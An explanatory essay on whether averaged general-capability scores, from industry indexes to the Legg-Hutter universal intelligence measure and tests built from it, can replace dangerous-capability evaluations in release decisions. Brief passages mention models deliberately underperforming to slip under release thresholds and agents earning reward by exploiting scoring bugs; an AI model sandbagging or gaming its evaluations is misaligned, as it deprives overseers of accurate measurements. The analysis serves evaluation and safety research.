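# Can averaged measures of general AI capability serve as dangerous-capability tests?

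## What an averaged score is, and what a deployment threshold needs

An averaged capability measure is a single number that summarizes how well an AI system performs across many tasks or environments. Researchers and companies publish such numbers to compare language models and track progress from year to year. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do, or help a person do, one specific thing that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have written policies that tie the release of a new model to these evaluations. The more realistic evaluations are slow and expensive, and each covers only the danger it was designed to test. A general score costs far less. Whether it could fully or partly replace the specific tests depends on what goes into the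 average and what information a release decision requires.

### What goes into an average

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has studied the testing of AI systems for many years. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on that task. The weights add up to one. E is the expected value, used because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The formula doesn't specify the tasks, the weights or the scoring rule, so anyone computing a score must choose them first.

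A current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. The November 2026 version combines nine tests, from physics problems to changes in open-source software, in four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General) that each count for 25% of the index. The scoring rules differ between tests. In one test of office automation, a model's score is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any guardrail. Another test, AA-Briefcase, is graded mostly by comparing two models' work side by side, which produces an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

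Hernández-Orallo points out that results must be commensurate before anyone averages them, because a task scored from 0 to 10,000 will dominate the average over a task scored from 0 to 1. An Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis rescales it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 200 Elo points then adds 0.1 to the test's result and, at a weight of 15%, adds 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made that 3 points. The scoring rule therefore determines part of the weighting, though few readers will look for it there.

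There is also no neutral set of weights, because a useful average has to favour some problems. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that if M includes every possible problem, and shuffling the problems leaves their probabilities unchanged, all methods do equally well on average. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes two systems, one of which is ahead when difficulties 1 to 10 count equally, and the other when the range runs to 20. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a principled set of weights, summing over all computable environments and giving the simplest ones the most weight.

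An averaged score also depends on how the average is taken. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), divide human cognition into ten domains and weight each at 10%, which gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used the same ten sub-scores and changed only the type of mean. GPT-5's score fell from 58% under the arithmetic mean to 16% under the geometric mean and 0% under the harmonic mean, because it had scored zero on storing long-term memories. The geometric mean would also have been zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that equal weights treat a total lack of long-term memory as no worse than a total lack of speed.

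Fourati and Reynolds are right to worry about gaps when judging whether a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. But a model with an expert's command of virology and no long-term memory might be very dangerous, even though the harmonic mean of its scores would be near zero. Besides the average, Hernández-Orallo lists the maximum and minimum results over the task set. The maximum is closer to what matters when an attacker needs only one working way into a network, while the minimum over the steps is closer when someone must complete every step of making a virus. Deciding which applies requires an account of how the harm would come about.

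### Testing for one danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause severe harm with an AI system, by what route, and with which of its capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure. After writing the threat model, staff build a suite of tasks to stand in for those capabilities, since testing them directly would be dangerous. They then decide at what level of capability misuse could occur and map that level to a measurable score. If the model scores below that, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards.

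The argument can be no stronger than its threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which requires a plausible "causal pathway for a severe harm", but objects that no third party validates the company's threat models.

It also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers try different prompts, supply tools, allow more time for reasoning and sometimes train the model further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals. Developers often base the pass mark on the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model remains well below expert level on a key technical task, they take this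 as evidence that a barrier to the harm remains. This reasoning assumes that only near-expert ability is dangerous, as the Forum notes.

Three kinds of test are common. Knowledge questions are the cheapest. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical laboratory problems, and one leading model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and record whether it succeeds. Human uplift trials compare how well people do with the model against how well others do with only the internet.

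Language models can help novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with work in a physical laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a physical laboratory attempting the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were finished by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

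That is 4 people against 5, so the trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. Its confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The two studies do establish that a large gain on written problems does not necessarily produce a comparable gain in laboratory work. If a biology test can mislead about biological risk in this way, a general score, which is a less direct measure of the harm, needs more supporting evidence.

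### Why one number is attractive

Cost is the obvious reason to use an averaged score in place of a dangerous-capability test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in June 2026, the average price of running one task ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. At the higher price, 5,000 tasks would cost about $16,000. By comparison, Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped biosafety laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions.

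A single scale also lets a developer compare a new model with an older one. If the older model proved safe enough to release and the new one scores consistently below it, the new one is probably safe enough too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and reports that it is often sufficient for models behind the frontier.

A specific test can find only the danger its designers had in mind, but a broad score might jump when a model gains abilities that no one has thought to test. The jump would at least give people a reason to start looking. The Forum similarly argues that general knowledge benchmarks can pick up leaps that specialised ones miss. It adds that developers can track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, during training.

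### Four requirements

A number used to decide whether to release a model has to track the harm at issue, be hard to game in either direction, have a scale that means the same thing over time, and be available before the decision is due.

Whether a score tracks the harm is a question of validity, which the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, defines as how well a tool measures what it is claimed to measure. If every result lies between 0 and 1, a task with weight p can change the average by at most p. Suppose that one task in an equally weighted suite of 1,000 calls for writing a working cyberattack. A model that goes from 0 to 1 on this task raises its average by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The average gives warning only if the dangerous ability arrives together with many others, which may often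 happen. But the Frontier Model Forum cautions that two models can do equally well on general tests while one of them has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk.

Developers can gain from either high or low test scores, depending on how the scores are used. A company that wants to top a leaderboard benefits from a high score, and may benefit if test questions end up in its training data. When a release threshold applies, a low score is more useful to the company, and some models can underperform on purpose. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends keeping test materials secure so that developers have less opportunity to game them. This helps prevent inflated scores but does little to prevent deflated ones, because a model can answer a question incorrectly on purpose without having seen it in advance.

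A deployment threshold also needs a scale that stays the same, or the threshold will mean something different from one year to the next. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. A rule restricting every model above 55 would have applied to the leading models in December and to none of them in January, though no model had become weaker. Revisions also affect some models more than others. The changes of June 2026 lowered GPT-5.5 from 60 to 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 57 to 46. By October, the index no longer included the test that had the largest weight in June.

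Artificial Analysis has good reason for all this, because a test stops separating the leading models once they all do well on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. But a legal or corporate threshold can't rely on a revised test until there is some way to link its new scores to the old ones.

General scores look strongest on speed. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated benchmark comparisons take days, and that tests of specific barriers to harm take between a few days and a couple of weeks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when newer models already led the field. Developers need an answer even before training ends, rather than by release day, if capable attackers might steal the model during training or the model might act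 on its own in the developer's systems.

### Deciding and screening

A test can err in two ways. It misses when a model has the dangerous ability but scores below the threshold, and it gives a false alarm when a model scores above the threshold without having the ability. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let q be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, C the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm, and assume that acting on the alarm prevents the harm. Acting is then the better choice when q · C > (1 − q) · F, or equivalently when q > F / (F + C). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is better whenever q is above 1%.

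How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. A deployment threshold is a score or finding, fixed in advance, that decides whether a model may be released, or with which safeguards. A false alarm at this stage can keep a harmless and useful product off the market. A screen is a cheap first test that decides only whether fuller testing is needed, so a false alarm leads to extra testing that costs some money and takes perhaps two weeks. The cutoff for a screen can therefore be much lower, and a measure too rough to defend as a deployment threshold may work quite well as a screen. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may lean towards testing too many models because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

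If a screen wrongly flags a model, fuller testing corrects the error, but a model that it wrongly clears gets no further tests. The Forum reports that developers typically exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators such as general reasoning benchmarks, and treat that early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk. The general score then in effect decides whether those models are tested for dangerous capabilities. Some developers also exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, but the Forum describes an exception for models with specialised abilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a model could be small and do poorly on almost every general test, yet still warrant close examination by a biologist.

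## The universal intelligence formula

General tests can overlook narrow models, and one apparent solution is to widen the average until it covers every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, took this approach about as far as mathematics allows. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalizes that definition as an average over every environment a computer could simulate.

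### The terms of the formula

An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, written μ, is anything that responds to them. They take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replying with an action. Legg and Hutter took the idea of reward from experiments on animals, where a researcher can't explain the task and has to offer food instead. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

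An agent could go on collecting rewards forever, so something has to keep the total finite. The usual method is to discount later rewards, but the discount rate determines how far ahead the agent should plan, and Legg and Hutter didn't want a setting that someone would have to choose. Instead they admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is the total reward it can expect there:

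V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

The environments must also be computable, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. This condition is loose enough to include games of chance as well as chess, and no known law of physics violates it.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

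They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop will print it. A trillion random bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The programs run on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine. An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and its weight is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. The whole formula is

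Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1.

This is Hernández-Orallo's general average with the tasks and weights filled in. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

### AIXI and why nobody can compute the score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far. It starts from the weights 2^(−K), adjusts them for how well each environment predicted that experience, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Its score is the highest by construction because Υ uses the same starting weights.

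No one can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To find the K of an environment, a researcher would have to check every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify them all. The researcher could run all the candidates in parallel and lower the estimate whenever a shorter program turned up, but would never know whether the current estimate was final. Hutter also described a restricted version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long, with t steps of computation each. It needs on the order of t · 2^l steps, which is infeasible even for programs of a few hundred bits.

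Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fatal flaw, because they offer a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of checks can confirm but which still explains what the checks are for. Practical tests such as the C-test and AIQ use computable substitutes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops AIQ from the formula.

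### How much a dangerous task weighs

An environment with a K of 10 bits has a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.001, so an agent that goes from total failure to perfect success there gains about a thousandth of a point. At 20 bits, the most it can gain is about a millionth. At 1,000 bits, the weight is 2^(−1000), or roughly 10^(−301), which is too small for any measurement to detect.

A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text. A realistic simulation of a company's network, with its operating systems, user accounts and software flaws, would need vastly more, as would a simulated virology laboratory. A short program can generate an intricate world, because K measures the length of the description and not the size of the thing described. But a test of hacking needs a particular network and rule for what counts as a break-in, and every arbitrary detail adds bits. Even many such tests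 together carry little weight, because all the programs that begin with the same 1,000-bit network simulator have a combined weight of at most 2^(−1000).

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, points out in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that for any amount, however small, there is a level of complexity above which all environments combined contribute less than that amount to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) puts this level at around 100 bits, with almost all environments above it. The figure is an illustration given without a derivation, and the actual level depends on the reference machine.

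Legg and Hutter intended specialised skill to add little to a system's score. Their example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. By their reasoning, it would score below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past. That ranking is sensible as a measure of generality, but a system that could break into banks and do nothing else would also score close to zero, so a low Υ is no evidence that a model is safe.

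A high score would be more informative. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent could presumably learn to attack computer networks, given time and access. But the formula mostly measures how well an agent works out the rules of small, abstract environments without prior knowledge, while much of the danger in a language model may come from what it already knows about the real world. Two models that differed only in their knowledge of virology would have almost identical scores.

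Hibbard thinks the formula is wrong to give simpler environments more weight. He argues that the environments function as exam questions, and harder questions should arguably earn more credit. But infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero, so his alternative does not use an average. An agent plays a guessing game against opponents with at most m internal states, and its score is the largest m at which it learns to predict every opponent. This gives proper credit for difficulty, but a guessing game is no closer to a computer network or a laboratory than the original formula is.

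### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter rely on the invariance theorem, which says that changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for an object with a K of a million, but Υ uses K as an exponent, so the same difference can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected little effect on highly intelligent ones if the machine was simple.

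Hibbard showed how large the effect can be in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), and an earlier version, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), contains the proofs. The construction works for any environment. For chess, it uses a machine on which the one-digit program "1" runs chess, and every program from an ordinary machine still works but needs ten zeros in front of it. Chess then has a K of 1 and a weight of one half. The ten zeros divide every other weight by 1,024, so all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001. On this machine, every agent's score is half its value at chess, plus less than 0.001, so Deep Blue would be close to the top.

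The theorem covers every agent and every environment, which matters if a score is used as a deployment threshold. A developer who could choose the machine could give half the weight to an environment in which its model earns no reward, and the model would score almost zero.

Weighting all environments equally does not solve the problem, because Hibbard also proved a "no free lunch" result for agents. It covers environments that have a finite number of states and never return to the same state, with equal weight for all environments of the same size. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 at a certain point, there is a twin that behaves identically up to that point and gives 0, so the past carries no information about the future. The result does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because its weights are unequal, but they then have to justify the environments it favours.

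Hutter returned to the problem eight years after the original paper. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call their results "entirely negative". They study AIXI under different reference machines, using a version of the measure that discounts future rewards. The reference machine determines AIXI's initial beliefs, and some machines give it beliefs it can never correct.

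Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer can carry out, however bad, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. The choice of machine can make this environment about 99% likely at the outset. Deviating then has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the expected value of doing so is higher than that. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so AIXI never finds evidence that deviating is safe. In their example, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about it does worse than random guessing.

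An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum Υ when the measure uses another. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine. This result applies to every AI system that runs on a computer. For agents with a fixed, finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which every policy is optimal, so all agents tie. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

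### Can anything fix the choice?

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural, so we can't easily rule out Hibbard's chess machine by requiring a simple, natural one, even though nobody would use his in practice. Leike and Hutter discuss work by Markus Müller, who tried to derive a stable distribution over universal machines from how easily they simulate one another, but found that none exists.

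Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and an agreed standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. If agents have long lifetimes, this would exclude the machine on which they all tie, because that machine needs an extra bit for every step of the lifetime to run the standard machine's programs. The rule is much weaker against dogmatic machines, since the one that makes the trap 99% likely can run the standard machine's programs with about seven extra bits. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. The suggestion also doesn't settle who chooses the standard machine.

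Another reply is that experience will overcome a bad starting point. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes placing existing scientific knowledge before the data that a system has to predict. After such a long record, the choice of machine makes little difference to the predictions. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) makes the same proposal for "reasonable" machines.

This works well for prediction, because the data arrive whatever the predictor believes, but an agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it tries. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out conditions under which an agent like AIXI learns to act well from a history that explores enough, but the agent won't necessarily explore enough by itself. A teacher who made a dogmatic AIXI try the alternatives could therefore correct it through practice, though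 *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) notes that the history may have to be very long. Practice improves the agent but doesn't change the weights in Υ, so a well-trained agent could still score high on one machine and low on another.

For anyone interested in real risks, the most promising reply is to give up neutrality and choose a machine that resembles the real world. Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and upper and lower limits on program length. Short programs in such a language tend to produce worlds where similar actions have similar results, as they often do in physics. One could also build in a network simulator, so that specifying an intrusion task would take only a few more bits.

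The designer of the machine would then decide the weight of hacking. That may be reasonable, but it amounts to selecting tasks and weights by hand, which the universal formula was supposed to avoid. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls Legg and Hutter's measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it directly with a finite list of tasks, each with its own difficulty weight.

### Simplicity and reward

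Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) would still object to the weights. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the attempt to judge intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but they know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern computing costs and how well a model generalises beyond its training data. The world contains both simple particles and complicated societies. They also complain that people mean very different things by "simple".

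Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has chosen a machine, so the complaint about vagueness applies only to that choice. Legg and Hutter could also answer that the weights needn't describe how common each environment is. They want a test in which using Occam's razor helps on average, and some decline in the weights is unavoidable.

For a release decision, though, I think Dominitz and Manski's objection is stronger than they make it.

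The weights in Υ suit an agent that might find itself in any computable world, but a developer already knows which world the model will enter. The developer needs to know how likely and how severe each harm would be in that world, and neither depends on the length of a program.

Another problem is that the formula measures ability only by reward, which doesn't always depend on ability. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. They also describe a game in which a player wins $10 for each "yes", until the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter accept such cases because they expect good reasoning to earn more reward on average. Hibbard is less confident, since lucky early moves in simple, heavily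 weighted environments may add more to a score than good decisions in very hard ones.

We can't assume that an environment built to reward a particular ability does so. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* makes this point about creativity, arguing that it would beg the question to assume that an environment intended to reward creativity succeeds. Similarly, if a simulated network gives a reward when a file is transferred, an agent might earn it by defeating the network's defences or by finding a bug in the scoring program, and V would be the same in both cases.

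## Tests built from the formula

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but researchers can estimate it from a sample of environments. Other researchers have kept the underlying theory but replaced the interactive environments with sequences for the system to continue. Both approaches have produced tests that run on real systems.

### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness built their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) on a convenient fact about coin tosses. If a computer writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). Short programs therefore appear often and long ones rarely, roughly as the formula requires, and nobody has to work out K. The estimate is the plain average over N sampled programs,

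Υ̂(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ),

where V̂ is the total reward that agent π earned in one trial of program pᵢ.

The programs are written in BF, a language with only eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read, write, and mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that programs could include chance. In each round the program reads the agent's past actions, then writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Legg and Veness threw out any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round, which also removed those that would never finish. About 90% stayed within the limit.

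A random program may also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so a random bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. An agent that acts at random then scores zero on average, and an environment that rewards every agent equally adds nothing to their expected scores.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, the three versions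 of Q-learning from simplest to most refined, and then MC-AIXI. Shorter trials lowered the scores and changed the ranking only for MC-AIXI, which learns slowly.

Legg and Veness then varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order of reward and observation, discounting later rewards, and raising the limit on computation. The results stayed much the same. But these are small changes to one machine, and Hibbard's proof that some machine will favour any given environment still holds. Legg and Veness took some hope from BF being the first machine they had tried. The expected ranking is also fairly weak evidence, since half of the agents were refinements of the same algorithm.

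Nearly 40% of the usable random programs had ten symbols or fewer. Once programs reached 30 symbols, Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible. If all eight symbols are equally likely, a particular 30-symbol program comes up less than once in 10^27 draws, so a sample of 10,000 will almost never include an environment that anyone had in mind. A simulated company network, which has a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, would be missing from AIQ.

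### People against Q-learning

The idea of giving random agents a score of zero came from Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who in 2010 proposed an "anytime" intelligence test for people, animals and machines. The test would adapt its difficulty to the subject. The examiner could stop it at any time and still have a score, which would be more reliable the longer the test ran.

In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried a simplified version on 20 people and on Q-learning. Each environment was a map of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern. Subjects received a reward for landing in the same cell as Good and a penalty for landing in the same cell as Evil. The people saw coloured cells and abstract symbols, and had to discover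 what the symbols did. Each person completed seven exercises of 20 to 80 moves, and Q-learning was given the same ones.

The human participants, who were doctoral students, researchers and professors, averaged 0.237 on a scale from −1 to 1. Q-learning, which is little more than a table of numbers with a rule for updating it, averaged 0.259. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Some features of the experiment put people at a disadvantage. Most participants said they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and the colours distracted them. Insa Cabrera had also tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings. But people, unlike the algorithm, could carry lessons from one exercise to the next. Insa Cabrera doubts that longer exercises would have helped people much against Q-learning, which needs many moves to learn and would have benefited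 too.

A common way to validate a test is to give it to groups known to differ, and this prototype failed that check. It worked better within each group, as both people and Q-learning earned less reward in more complex environments. Insa Cabrera concludes that a test may suit humans and machines separately without placing them on a common scale. He attributes much of the failure to how the environments are chosen, because short random programs almost never produce a world where earlier knowledge or social skill is useful. Legg and Veness likewise suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

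Equal scores can hide enormous differences in ability, which makes them dangerous to rely on in a release decision. A university researcher can do many things, including harmful ones, that Q-learning cannot.

### Difficulty as search effort

Legg and Veness acknowledge another weakness in AIQ. They know the length of one program that produces each environment, but not how complex the environment really is. The older C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, does assign a difficulty to every question. Each question is a letter sequence that a very simple computer can generate, and the subject has to continue it.

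The difficulty of a sequence x is its Levin complexity, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) }, over every program p that produces x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. Unlike K, Kt can be computed, because a program that runs for too long can no longer be the minimum. One way to find the rule behind a sequence is to try all possible programs, giving shorter ones more time. This search takes at most about 2^ℓ(p) · τ(p) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number, so each additional bit doubles the work. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a Kt of 30, which corresponds to about a billion steps of search.

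A fair question also needs a single defensible answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, or with d, if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. Both rules are about equally short, so the C-test excludes the sequence. Hernández-Orallo calls a sequence "unquestionable" when no other rule of similar length gives a different continuation.

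Finding the shortest program took a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test required running over two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a program with 15 symbols. The simple computer also had no built-in information about the world, so a list of weekdays would have been as hard to describe as seven arbitrary strings of letters.

### A language model as the reference machine

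In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaces the simple computer with a language model and calls the result C-test ONE. A language model can follow instructions in ordinary English, so a prompt can serve as a program. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one modest graphics card.

The length of a program is now a matter of how predictable its words are. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8, that token costs 3 bits, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The cost of a description p, given the terms x that the examinee can already see, is

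c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁).

The difficulty of finding the continuation y is then

Kt(y | x) = min { c(p | x) + log₂ τ }, over every description p that leads the model from x to y,

where τ is the number of tokens that the model uses, including its reasoning.

One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a list that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" and continues clockwise around the Mediterranean, so Albania comes next. A model that has learned the map might continue the list without help. The description would then be empty, and the difficulty would be just the logarithm of the reasoning time. A model that has not learned the pattern might need a hint, and the words of the hint would add to the difficulty. Listing the remaining countries in the description would also work, but each country would add to the difficulty.

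To produce the questions, Hernández-Orallo had Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, invent rules on assorted themes. It wrote 151 items, which then went through three filters:

- **Validity:** Gemini had to get the same sequence when it followed the rule again from scratch. 107 items passed.
- **Unquestionability:** No rival rule could fit the visible terms, lead to a different continuation and cost about as little as the intended rule. The margin was 20.6 bits, the price of the cheapest "except" clause, so that the intended rule with one exception added did not count as a rival. 71 items passed.
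- **Certification:** Qwen3-14B had to produce the continuation, usually up to 20 terms, with the help of some description. 51 items passed.

Certification allows a weak model such as Qwen3-14B to set questions for a stronger one, because the weak model only has to follow the rule when someone supplies it, not discover it.

One of the certified items interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, starting "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 visible terms include only four tastes, and the next term should be the fifth, umami. Without help, Qwen3-14B went back to sweet. The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" didn't change the answer. With the 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes", the model got everything right using 1,184 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

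### What the twelve models scored

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had three attempts per item and had to get all the next five terms right. On the tastes item, 14 of the 36 attempts succeeded, and the most common mistake was again to return to sweet.

Across the 51 items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

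| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, the fitted success rate falls to two thirds at 129 bits and one third at 190, which puts its ability at about 160 bits. The hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Between 190 and 380 bits, the examiner knows the answers to questions that the strongest model mostly fails, which leaves more room for measuring future models than most benchmarks do.

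The abilities also agree fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many ordinary benchmarks into one scale. The rank correlation is 0.76 across the ten models that have an ECI score. So 51 odd sequences can come close to the ranking from a large collection of benchmarks, although ten models is a small sample.

### SuperARC and the role of knowledge

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a 2026 paper, start from the same theory and reach a much harsher verdict on language models. In their main test, a model receives a short sequence and must write a formula that reproduces it. They sort the correct answers into three types. Some formulas capture a real pattern, others list the positions of the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the rest just print the sequence. The score is

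φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers of each type, in that order, and each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the formulas compress the sequences.

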